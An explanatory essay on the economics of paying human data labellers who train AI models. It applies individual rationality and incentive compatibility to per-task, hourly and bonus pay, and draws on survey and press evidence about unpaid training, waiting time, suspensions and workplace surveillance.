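# Individual rationality and incentive compatibility in paying human data labellers

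## How labelling work is bought and why its quality is hard to pay for

Data labelling means producing the examples and judgements used to train and test machine-learning models. A labeller, also called an annotator or data worker, is a person paid to do this work. The buyer is whoever sets the pay rule, which may be the AI company itself or a vendor working for it. Economists put two conditions on such a deal. Individual rationality requires that the labeller expects to be at least as well off taking the job as doing the best available alternative. Incentive compatibility requires that the behaviour the buyer wants is also the behaviour that serves the labeller best. A buyer can usually meet individual rationality by paying more, but incentive compatibility is harder to meet because it depends on what the buyer can observe, and a buyer of labels observes very little about their quality.

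### The work and the middlemen

The simplest labelling is classification, in which a labeller outlines the pedestrians in a street photograph or marks a post as violent, and a model learns to do the same. The work can be grim. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and trace them.

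Chatbots created demand for a different product, the preference label. The labeller reads a request and two answers written by a model, and picks the better one. Other labellers write the answers themselves, as examples for the model to imitate. A growing share of the work now requires professional expertise. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese edition of an investigation by the American journalist Josh Dzieza, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain, and some look for requests that make the model fail. One group spent 16-hour days inventing the presentations, meeting notes and financial forecasts of an imaginary company, so that another group could test a model inside it. Pay ranges from a few cents a task to the $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for attorneys, a rate reported in PYMNTS's *AI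 Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

AI companies mostly contract this work out. The intermediaries that supply professionals include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, who named 28 vendors. One of them, GlobalLogic, employs some of its workers directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, so a person rating Google's search results may be three contracts away from Google.

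Information gets lost in both directions between the AI company and the workers. Dzieza's workers knew the company only as "the client", and outsiders don't learn much more. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university research centre's scoring of AI developers, records that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Anthropic published its standards for these workers' wellbeing, but not their pay or the vendors' names.

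### Forms of pay

Buyers on open marketplaces usually pay per task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) explains that a buyer on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Toloka offers a fixed sum for each unit of work, while Prolific requires the buyer to estimate how long the task takes and calculate a minimum payment from an hourly rate. Vendors of expert work more often pay by the hour and track the time with software.

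Buyers then add conditions, most commonly that they will pay only for finished work they have checked and accepted. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of news stories in four languages, paid Toloka workers 26 US cents for each accepted comparison of two articles. A majority vote among labellers served as the quality check. Workers whose answers failed the check could appeal, and they still got 15 cents if the comments submitted with their answers followed the instructions. These terms are fairly gentle compared with those on the platforms that *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) covers, where clients set the pay, grant bonuses and accept or reject work in ways that look arbitrary to workers.

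Bonuses instead pay extra for good results. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI systems on office tasks, paid people a daily salary to do the same tasks in order to learn how long they take. Among the people whose work passed an expert's check, the top quarter received 1.5 times the base amount. Anyone who failed the check had to fix the work and got a score of zero for it.

Two vendors, Mercor and micro1, have published advice to their clients on what these forms of payment encourage, and both recommend paying by the hour. Mercor writes that labellers paid per task speed through the instructions, take shortcuts, pick the easy tasks and do the minimum that keeps them out of trouble. micro1 adds that they stop asking for clarification, since a question takes time and earns nothing. It thinks hourly pay encourages "perfection and double-checking".

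These are statements of practice by companies with something to sell. Mercor takes a fixed percentage of what the labeller earns and micro1 bills for hours worked, so both gain from a larger bill. Mercor concedes that a vendor on such terms has a reason to recommend over-qualified people. But *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between labellers, reaches the same conclusion about per-task pay from the academic literature. Simple arithmetic also supports it. At 25 cents a task, a labeller who spends one minute on each task earns $15 an hour, while one who spends the three minutes the task deserves earns $5.

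The case for hourly pay is weaker than vendors suggest. An hourly wage removes the reason to rush but gives labellers no reason to be careful, because they earn the same for an hour of attentive work as for an hour of daydreaming. Mercor itself lists labellers wasting time among the drawbacks, and its remedies are to recruit trustworthy people, keep them happy and look into anyone unusually slow. These remedies may well work, but they are separate from the hourly wage.

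Hourly pay also tends to come with a cap on the hours per task, which makes it in effect a price per task and brings back the pressure to hurry. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris worked for Mercor using software that logged his time to the second, and he could lose pay for time it classed as unproductive. Each task had a time allowance, and people who exceeded it tended to disappear from the project, so he read the instructions with the tracker off and finished the job unpaid when the allowance ran out. Another worker saw the allowance for the same kind of task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Mercor says the software is necessary to record hours accurately and stop cheating.

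Pressure to work quickly can also come from the vendor's contract with the AI company. micro1 warns its clients that AI companies commonly pay the vendor per task while the vendor pays labellers per hour. Every minute a labeller spends thinking then reduces the vendor's margin, so the vendor will push for speed whatever the labeller's own terms are. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with a time estimate thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. This is consistent with micro1's warning, though the survey recruited through social media and workers' networks and so probably over-represents people with a grievance.

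One fix is to pay for quality directly, which Mercor lists among its hybrid options. Mercor notes that somebody has to define an objective quality rating, and that labellers will dispute the rating.

### What the buyer cannot see

A labeller's effort is hard for the buyer to observe. Labellers work at home, at hours they choose, and often as independent contractors. Mercor recommends this status for most projects, and it obliges the buyer to leave workers some freedom over when and how they work. Tracking software can count keystrokes, but it can't detect whether a labeller read both answers before picking one.

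Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, put this into a small model that is useful for thinking about the problem. A labeller treats some fraction η (the Greek letter eta) of the items with care and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose that a share p of all people would prefer answer A to answer B. A careful labeller is in effect a random draw from those people, so the chance that the labeller picks A is

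ηp + (1 − η)/2.

If 60% of people prefer A to B, a perfectly careful labeller (η = 1) picks A with probability 0.6, and one who answers at random (η = 0) picks it with probability 0.5. The buyer sees a single A or B and has to guess which kind of labeller produced it. Liu and colleagues don't assume that labellers mean any harm, since tiredness is enough to make them careless.

Skill is just as hard to observe, and it is easy to confuse with effort, because an expert who rushed and a novice who worked carefully can give the same wrong answer. The difference matters for pay, since a bonus may get the expert to slow down but won't give the novice the missing knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, treats the choice of whom to ask as a design problem because labellers differ in reliability and expertise. A CV helps only somewhat. Futurism,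 relaying an investigation by the magazine Inc., describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with subject experts. According to Scale's internal documents, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text over eleven months in 2023 and 2024. The output alone would not show whether they were unable to do the work or did not try.

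Buyers can check the answers to some tasks directly, such as by running a program to see if it works. Dzieza explains in 凤凰网 that no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, which is why AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics. But someone then has to judge the rubrics, and some of the workers Dzieza describes do this for a living. Preference labels are even harder to check. Two attentive people can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being wrong, so Liu and colleagues say there is typically no "true label" to compare with. The news-comparison project used a majority vote instead, which is sensible but means paying for agreement rather than truth.

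Buyers can't easily pay labellers according to how well the finished model performs, because its performance is hard to trace to any one person's labels. In the standard method, which Rawat (2026) sets out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the developer first gathers comparisons from many people. It then fits one scoring model to all the comparisons, so that answers people preferred get higher scores, and trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This blends each labeller's work with everyone else's and often, Liu and colleagues add, with data that other AI systems generated. If 200 people contribute equally and one of them starts choosing answers by coin flip, the share of random labels in the pool rises by half a percentage point. The finished model goes through dozens of evaluations long after the work was done, and none of them measures that person's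 labels separately. In principle the buyer could retrain the model without one labeller's data and compare the two versions, but doing that for each of 200 people would almost certainly cost far more than the labels did.

Quality still matters to the buyer. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20 per cent of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, and experiments in which the trained model gets worse as the noise increases. Careless work does damage when there is enough of it, but the buyer can't trace that damage to individual labellers.

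### The vocabulary and a running example

Economists developed principal-agent theory for this kind of situation long before anyone labelled data for a chatbot. Here the buyer is the principal and the labeller is the agent. Both Liu and colleagues and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) apply the theory to labelling more or less unchanged.

A contract is a rule, announced before the work, that sets what the buyer pays for each result the buyer can observe. The buyer can't observe care, so a promise of "$15 if you were careful" couldn't be enforced. The buyer can instead offer "$15 if your answer matches ours on the item we checked", which rewards care only to the extent that careful work is more likely to match.

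Effort cost is the time, strain and attention that careful work takes from the labeller, expressed in money. The outside option is the value to the labeller of the best alternative to the job, such as work on another platform, a shift in a café or an afternoon off. Liu and colleagues call this value "leisure utility".

Moral hazard arises when the buyer cannot observe effort on the job. The labeller bears the whole burden of being careful, while most of the benefit goes to someone else. A private type is a fact about the labeller, such as skill or how burdensome they find careful work, that the labeller knows before taking the job and the buyer does not. The two conditions from the start of this section apply to both. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines them for people with private types, where the designer wants each person to report their type honestly. In labelling,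 the buyer usually wants care, though honesty also matters. Rawat writes that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", and in labelling the mechanism is mostly the pay.

Suppose a buyer offers a batch of labelling that takes one hour, and the labeller can do it in either of two ways.

| Way of working | Effort cost of the batch | Chance that a checked answer is right |
|---|---|---|
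| Careful | $4 | 0.9 |
| Careless | $1 | 0.5 |

The batch takes an hour whether or not the labeller is careful, so carelessness saves attention but not time. Guessing between two answers would give a 0.5 chance of being right. The labeller's outside option, the best other use of the hour, is worth $10 after subtracting the effort it would take.

The labeller is assumed to care only about expected money, and so values a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20 equally. Real people mostly prefer the certain $10. Liu and colleagues include that preference in their model, which makes the mathematics more complicated. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of actual costs.

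Assume also that the buyer knows every number in the table but not which row the labeller chose. Checking an answer gives only some evidence of that choice, because careful labellers get one in ten wrong and careless ones get half of them right.

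## Individual rationality: when taking the job is worth it

Economists write individual rationality as the constraint

E[U(pay)] − effort cost ≥ outside option.

Pay may depend on a result nobody knows in advance, such as whether a checked answer is right. The labeller then accepts the job if E[U(pay)] minus the effort cost is at least as large as the outside option. U is a utility function, which converts an amount of money into its value to the labeller. E is the expectation, the average over all possible results weighted by their probabilities, so a 0.9 chance of $20 and a 0.1 chance of nothing give an expected pay of $18. Liu and colleagues use the same inequality for people who label preferences, where the uncertain part is the outcome of the company's quality check. The labeller in the running example cares only about expected money, so U(pay) equals the pay and every term is in dollars.

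Outside options differ a great deal from person to person, and not only in wages. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she works while her daughter plays and naps, because she can't afford childcare. A job outside the home at the same wage would be worth less to her by the cost of that childcare. Another interviewee gave up a campus job after catching COVID three times. Buyers also take local alternatives into account. According to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Scale AI's labelling platform Outlier hires all over the world and pays what is customary in each country, as would a buyer trying to satisfy individual rationality as cheaply as possible. The investigation also found a black market in European accounts, presumably because they give people with low outside options access to pay meant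 for people with high ones.

### What flat pay buys

Suppose the buyer pays a flat sum for the one-hour batch, whatever the quality of the answers. Careful work costs the labeller $4 of effort and the outside option is worth $10, so the job is worth taking and doing carefully only if it pays at least $14. Careless work costs $1 of effort, so the job is worth taking and doing carelessly if it pays at least $11.

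| Flat pay | Net of effort, careful | Net of effort, careless | Worth taking against an outside option of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6 | $9 | Neither |
| $11 | $7 | $10 | Careless work only |
| $14 | $10 | $13 | Either, but careless work leaves $3 more |
| $20 | $16 | $19 | Either, but careless work leaves $3 more |

At $11, the job is worth taking only if the labeller guesses. At $14, it is worth taking even if the labeller works carefully, but guessing still leaves them $3 better off. Raising flat pay to $20 doesn't change that difference, because it adds the same amount to the payoff from guessing and the payoff from careful work. Individual rationality alone therefore gets labellers to take the job but gives them no reason to be careful. Some people work carefully anyway, out of pride or habit, and the effort costs in the table are wrong for them.

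### Three moments at which the constraint can hold

The formula leaves open what the labeller knows when taking the expectation. Economists distinguish three versions.

*Ex ante* individual rationality means that the job is worth taking before the labeller knows their own skill and costs. Suppose careful work costs half of all labellers $4 a batch and the other half $8, perhaps because they are reading in a second language, and nobody knows which group they are in until they try the work. The average cost is $6, so a flat payment of $16 leaves $10 on average, and the ex ante constraint just holds for people who intend to work carefully.

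*Interim* individual rationality means that the job is worth taking for a labeller who knows their own skill and costs but not yet the result of any check. At $16, the person with the $4 cost nets $12 and stays, while the person with the $8 cost nets $8 and would do better elsewhere. Keeping both doing careful work takes a payment of $18. Under Outlier's terms, neither side promises work, so labellers can leave as soon as they find out what the job costs them. A buyer who hires on such terms and wants people to stay has to satisfy the interim version.

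*Ex post* individual rationality means that the labeller has no reason to regret taking the job, whatever the result. If a buyer pays $20 when the checked answer is right and nothing when it is wrong, a careful labeller with the usual $4 cost expects 0.9 × $20 − $4 = $14. This is more than $10, so the interim constraint holds. But one time in ten, the same labeller gets no pay, wastes $4 of effort and has passed up an hour worth $10. To satisfy the ex post constraint, the buyer would have to pay at least $14 for careful work even when the answer is wrong.

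A job that is worth taking after every possible result is also worth taking on average, so the ex post version implies the interim one, which implies the ex ante one by the same reasoning. The reverse implications don't generally hold. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company and the labeller both know how burdensome effort is for the labeller, so the ex ante and interim versions coincide and the only remaining uncertainty is luck in the quality check.

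### Risk and limited liability

Most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. A utility function represents this if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Suppose a labeller is risk-averse, with utility U(pay) = √pay, and a certain $14 is just enough to cover careful effort and the outside option. Together, these require √14, or about 3.74, units of utility. Now suppose the buyer instead pays a sum X only if the checked answer is right, which happens with probability 0.9. The labeller accepts if 0.9 × √X is at least 3.74, so X must be at least about $17.28. The buyer then pays an average of 0.9 × $17.28 = $15.56, or $1.56 more than the flat rate. This premium compensates the labeller for uncertainty and leaves them no better off. It rises quickly as pay becomes less predictable. If careful work passed the check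 only 60% of the time, the average payment would have to be $23.33.

Labellers are plausibly risk-averse. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and people in that position can't easily go without a week's pay if their work is rejected.

Limited liability is a separate protection, under which the buyer can pay a labeller $0 but can't take money from them. Without it, a buyer could offer $18 for a right answer and charge $22 for a wrong one. A careful labeller who cares only about expected money would accept, since 0.9 × $18 − 0.1 × $22 = $14. Limited liability rules out the charge, and this restriction matters a good deal once the buyer also wants the pay to reward care.

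Limited liability protects labellers much less than ex post individual rationality does. It permits a labeller to receive nothing for an hour's careful work, and so to lose $14 in effort and forgone alternatives. Liu and colleagues also put a lower bound on pay, reasoning that a labeller would quit if the wage were too low. This works when the labeller knows the wage in advance. A labeller who learns of the low wage after submitting the work can only refuse the next job.

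### Where the constraint fails in practice

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. The two groups ran it between April and July 2025, after testing the questionnaire on union members, and interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each. Their recruitment method probably favoured people with a grievance, so the percentages may not hold for American labellers in general. A bias in the other direction is also likely, because people for whom the job was never worth it may have left before the survey reached them.

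**Rejected work.** Suppose the buyer pays $20 for an accepted batch and nothing for a rejected one. The job is worth taking if the buyer accepts at least 70% of careful batches, since 0.7 × $20 − $4 = $10. At or above that rate, the interim constraint holds, but the ex post constraint fails whenever the buyer rejects careful work. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, notes that Chinese platforms often pay only after work passes an assessment, so people can spend hours on tasks that earn nothing, while American platforms generally pay on submission. Some American platforms seem to be exceptions, since workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their work was rejected without explanation. Partial pay for failed work, which *CrossNews-UA* offered, reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

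The interim constraint also requires that labellers can estimate the chance that their work will be accepted. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics they had to meet were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described having to appeal after a reviewer without that expertise marked an answer down. A labeller who expects the buyer to accept 90% of batches, when the true figure is 60%, thinks the job is worth $14 after effort when it is worth $8. Until experience corrects the estimate, the labeller believes the constraint holds when it actually fails.

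**Unpaid training and tests.** Labellers usually train before they have earned anything, and training is how they learn whether they are good at the work and how tiring they find it. Among the respondents, 26% said they were not paid for training time, including 56% of independent contractors and 10% of full-time employees. Unpaid qualification tests were more common, at 53%.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with labellers at Outlier and its competitors, describes John, a labeller in Brighton whom Outlier offered $15 an hour. Over three months he spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, including two hours preparing for a project that never happened. If he earned the full rate for his paid hours, he made $540, or $11.25 for each of the 48 hours. In the running example, if the labeller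 works carefully throughout, the same ratio of training to paid work would raise the pay needed to make the job worth taking from $14 to $18.67 per paid hour.

When a job requires an unpaid test, candidates also risk failing it. Suppose the test takes an hour of careful work, which costs the candidate $14, and the job pays $16 an hour, $2 more than the least the candidate would accept for careful work. A candidate who is certain to pass needs seven hours of paid work to recover the cost of the test, and one with a 50% chance of passing has to expect fourteen hours if they pass. So the ex ante constraint can hold for a long project and fail for a short one. The ex post constraint fails for everyone who is turned down and for people who pass but then get no work, as happened to one worker in the survey.

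The interim constraint is easier to satisfy, because a labeller who has finished training can't get the time back. A buyer who doesn't pay for training can therefore keep labellers at $14 an hour, even if they would never have started had they known about the 12 hours of training.

**Unpaid waiting.** Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Of the 22 people who had worked out their hourly pay with waiting included, 16 (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. This group is small, and people who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to do the calculation. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour and median of 29 paid hours a week, someone who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.76 an hour.

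The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, describes a South African woman, given the pseudonym Tasneem, who spends much of her day refreshing her screen for work from the platform Mindrift. One project required workers to show interest by posting elephant emojis, and those who were slow missed out. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk in Michigan, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers would leave their computers on overnight and start at 3 a.m. when a good job appeared.

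Each task may well be worth taking when it arrives, because the labeller has already done the waiting. So the interim constraint can hold for each task while the ex ante constraint fails for the week. An hour of idle waiting for each hour of paid careful work would raise the necessary pay from $14 to $24. The increase is smaller for people who can cook or look after a child while they wait, which is one reason the same platform can suit a parent at home and be a bad deal for someone who needs a full week's income.

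Suppose a labeller accepts a one-hour batch for $14, but it takes two hours. The labeller puts in $8 of effort and gives up $20 of alternatives, so the batch should have paid $28. The interim constraint held for the task as advertised but fails for the actual one. The labeller may still finish after discovering this. The second hour takes another $4 of effort and $10 of forgone alternatives, but finishing earns the full $14 and stopping earns nothing, so finishing is just worth it.

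Outlier workers describe something close to this. According to AlgorithmWatch, a labeller who runs out of time can abandon the task or carry on at a reduced rate, which one worker called "better than nothing". On some projects, the pay drops to zero if the overtime also runs out. An American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two problems the system had flagged, but couldn't find the other and stood to earn nothing when the time ran out. AWU-CWA and TechEquity heard of a project on which people had two hours to make an AI model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. The advertised time was accurate and the result was partly luck, so a high enough price could have satisfied the interim constraint, but the ex post constraint would still have failed for everyone whose model behaved well.

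In the survey, 31% of respondents said a platform had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker was locked out for three months over an alleged breach of the guidelines, until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had made a mistake. Pawloski said that platforms give few reasons for suspensions because they don't want to help scammers. Scale AI's own documents describe fake work, so the concern is real, but the lack of explanation leaves honest labellers unable to judge their risk of suspension.

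If the platform also keeps money that the labeller has already earned, the ex post constraint fails for many tasks at once. AlgorithmWatch reports that a labeller in India spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers and earned roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account for breaching its policy and, by the worker's account, paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about unpaid work. Withholding earned pay also defeats the purpose of limited liability. No single task pays less than zero, but a suspension over the last task cancels the pay for earlier ones, much like a fine.

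A labeller who knows about this risk will take it into account before accepting. With a 5% chance of never receiving the money, a promised $14 is worth $13.30, and the buyer would have to promise about $14.74 to satisfy the interim constraint. A newcomer who has never heard of a suspension will probably accept the $14.

### Surveillance as a cost of taking the job

Labellers also give up some privacy, and a person who dislikes this will want more money for the same work. The constraint can account for this by also subtracting the amount the labeller would pay to avoid the monitoring.

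On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Each was on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

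noyb makes three allegations. It says that Outlier's site sends information about workers to advertising and analytics companies while they work, that workers must go through repeated biometric identity checks by a firm called Persona, and that Scale AI left requests for personal data unanswered. In noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the group describes the identity check as something workers are forced into in order to earn money. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) adds that, according to the French complaint, one tracker logged cursor movements and keyboard input and made network requests every few seconds.

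Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Scale AI also has a screen-recording tool, which contributors on some projects switch on themselves. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the company's August 2026 notice about the tool. The tool takes an image of the screen about once a minute and can pick up other tabs and private notifications. Anyone may refuse and still work on unmonitored projects, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require the tool. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

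Individual rationality depends largely on whether labellers knew about the monitoring beforehand. If they did, they could weigh it against the pay, and those who accepted presumably found the job worth it. If they found out afterwards, the interim constraint held only for the job they thought they were taking. If Scale AI disclosed the monitoring, as it claims, that answers this point but not the legal question. European law requires that people give consent freely, and a labeller may agree to recording only because they would lose the work by refusing. Popular AI points out that Scale AI's notice justifies the screen recordings by "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal ground involves weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights.

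A labeller who would give up $2 an hour to avoid the recording needs $16 an hour instead of $14 to do careful work. If the buyer has to pay that difference, recording makes sense only if it prevents at least $2 an hour in fraud and bad labels. But a labeller whose outside option is worth $8 instead of $10 will accept the recording at $14, so a buyer who can find enough people with poor alternatives can record them without raising pay.

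## Incentive compatibility: effort, honest answers and true skill

Individual rationality compares the job with the labeller's other options, while incentive compatibility compares different ways of doing the job. If the buyer wants some behaviour *a*, the constraint is

E[U(pay) given *a*] − cost of *a* ≥ E[U(pay) given *a′*] − cost of *a′*,

for every other behaviour *a′* open to the labeller. The outside option doesn't appear, because the labeller gives it up however they work. A contract can therefore meet one constraint and fail the other. Flat pay of $14 makes careful work worth taking, but guessing leaves the labeller $3 better off. A contract that pays $8 for a right answer and nothing else makes care the better way to do the job, but a careful labeller expects only $3.20 after effort and would turn it down.

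Incentive compatibility can concern effort, such as whether a labeller reads both answers before picking one. It can also concern reporting, since a labeller who has read both may still submit an answer they don't believe, or what labellers say about their own skill or costs before the work starts. A contract may give the right incentive for one of these behaviours but not another. Under flat pay, a labeller who has read both answers gains nothing by lying about them, but had no reason to read them. If the buyer pays for agreement with the majority, a labeller may read carefully and then submit whatever they expect others to choose. According to *Learning to Incentivize* (2016), research on paying for answers that nobody can verify began to include the cost of effort only in 2013.

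### The bonus that makes care worthwhile

Suppose the buyer in the running example checks one answer from the batch against a correct answer it already has, and pays a bonus *b* if the labeller got it right. Any base pay comes on top and is the same either way, so it cancels. Careful work is the labeller's best choice if

0.9*b* − 4 ≥ 0.5*b* − 1.

This simplifies to 0.4*b* ≥ 3, so the bonus must be at least $7.50. At exactly $7.50, both ways of working leave the labeller with $2.75 before base pay, and economists usually assume that the labeller then does what the buyer wants. A buyer who does not want to rely on this assumption can offer a bonus of $8, which makes careful work worth 20 cents more to the labeller than the alternative.

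The required bonus is the extra cost of care divided by the extra chance of passing the check, here $3 / 0.4 = $7.50. It doesn't depend on how well the job pays overall. If careless labellers passed 70% of the time, the bonus would have to be $15. If they never passed and careful labellers always did, $3 would be enough.

Labellers' costs also differ. For the labeller from the previous section who finds careful work twice as hard, at $8 a batch, the extra cost of care is $7 and the bonus has to be $17.50. A buyer who offers everyone $7.50 gets careful work from one group and guesses from the other. *Learning to Incentivize* lets costs vary in its model, and notes that the two papers that introduced effort costs in 2013 avoided this problem by assuming that everyone has the same cost and that the designer knows it.

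### Weaker and stronger versions

In the running example, the labeller's pay depends only on their own answer and the buyer's. When pay also depends on other labellers' answers, as under a majority vote, the labeller's best choice may depend on what the others do.

The weakest of the usual definitions of incentive compatibility requires only that honesty is a best choice if everyone else is honest, which economists call a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Suppose two labellers each get $1 when their answers match, and they match 80% of the time if both read carefully and answer honestly. Each may then do best by being honest as long as the other is. But if both always pick the answer on the left, they match every time without reading anything. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays better. *Learning to Incentivize* also warns of this problem in schemes that pay for agreement.

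A stronger definition requires that any departure from honesty lower the labeller's expected payoff. This excludes flat pay, under which lying earns as much as honesty. Some researchers also want the honest equilibrium to pay more than the alternatives, but *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that for any payment rule that doesn't use known answers, there is some setting in which labellers earn at least as much by all swapping the labels as by being honest. When everyone writes A for B and B for A, their answers agree exactly as often as before. Under the paper's own rule, honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy that everyone shares, apart from these swaps. That is probably good enough in practice, because strangers are unlikely to coordinate on a swap.

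The most demanding definition, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be a labeller's best choice whatever the others do. The $7.50 bonus meets this standard because the other labellers don't affect the check. A buyer also wants honesty to be strictly better than any other report, which is a separate requirement. Flat pay meets the dominant-strategy standard but not this one, because every report earns the same.

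Preference labels need a definition of incentive compatibility that covers both effort and honesty and doesn't rely on a correct answer. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model both choices and propose three properties. Going by the names, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility" is meant to rule out stable patterns in which people answer without looking, such as always picking the left option. "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" is a version of the requirement that honesty is best if others are honest. "Effort Competitiveness" concerns whether working harder pays. One of these alone wouldn't be enough, because a rule could make honesty an equilibrium but let everyone earn more by always picking the left option, or it could reward honest answers too little to justify the reading. Manyika and colleagues also propose a payment rule,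 Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove has all three properties.

Even a rule with all three assumes that the labeller has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers often don't, and make up an answer on the spot from cues in the wording. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on preference labels.) When they removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that inconsistency may be carelessness, which a bonus could reduce. But a labeller without a settled view isn't lying when they pick an answer, and paying them more for honesty won't give them a settled view.

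### Getting labellers to reveal their skill

A buyer might want to know before hiring how good or how costly each labeller is. The simplest approach is to ask, but the answer affects the pay. Suppose that, of the two groups in the previous section, the people with the $4 cost are skilled and those with the $8 cost are less skilled. Leaving aside for now how to get them to be careful, the buyer would like to pay the skilled group $14 and the other $18. If it offers these terms and asks people which group they belong to, everyone will claim the $8 cost.

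To hire both groups, the buyer therefore has to pay everyone $18, which is $4 more than the skilled labellers need to take the job. Economists call any gain beyond effort cost and outside option a rent. This $4 is an information rent, because the skilled labellers get it by knowing something the buyer doesn't. The buyer can avoid it by offering only $14, but then loses the less skilled group.

Garg, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Cost Optimal PAC Learning*, design an auction for buying labels from sellers such as paralegal agencies, which know from long experience how often their people make mistakes. The buyer doesn't know these error rates and never checks a label. In this model, more accurate sellers have higher costs per label because they could earn more elsewhere. Sellers are therefore tempted to overstate their accuracy to get a higher price.

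A simplified version with one agency shows how the buyer can get an honest answer. Suppose the agency gets either 20% of labels wrong, at a cost of 20 cents a label, or 30% wrong, at 10 cents. To train an equally good model, the buyer needs 1,000 labels from the accurate type or 1,500 from the noisy type. It offers these terms:

| Reported error rate | Labels bought | Payment | Profit if the true rate is 20% | Profit if the true rate is 30% |
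|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| 30% | 1,500 | $250 | −$50 | $100 |

Neither agency has a financial reason to lie, because the accurate one would lose $50 by claiming to be noisy and the noisy one would gain nothing by claiming to be accurate. But the noisy agency gets $250 for work that costs it $150, a rent of $100. If the buyer paid it only $150, it would claim an error rate of 20%, collect $200 and deliver 1,000 labels that were too poor for the purpose. In general, the rent goes to people who could profit by pretending to have higher costs. Those are the skilled labellers if skill makes the work easier, and the noisy ones in Garg and colleagues' model.

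Their full auction adds competition between agencies, each of which submits a sealed report of its error rate. The buyer calculates what enough labels to reach the target accuracy would cost from each agency, including an allowance for the rent, and gives the whole contract to the cheapest. It then finds the lowest error rate the winner could have reported and still won. An agency with that threshold rate would have had higher costs, and the buyer pays the winner at those costs for as many labels as the threshold agency would have supplied. If the winner's reported error rate requires more labels, the price of the extra ones falls step by step to the winner's own cost. An agency that overstates its errors to get a bigger contract therefore supplies the additional labels at a loss. Reporting the true rate is best whatever the other agencies do, and no honest agency loses money.

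Garg and colleagues also give a shorter payment formula, which pays the threshold price for every label. Under this formula, labellers can gain by lying when the number of labels they sell depends on what they report. A winner who makes 5 cents on each label could claim a higher error rate and sell more labels at the same profit per label.

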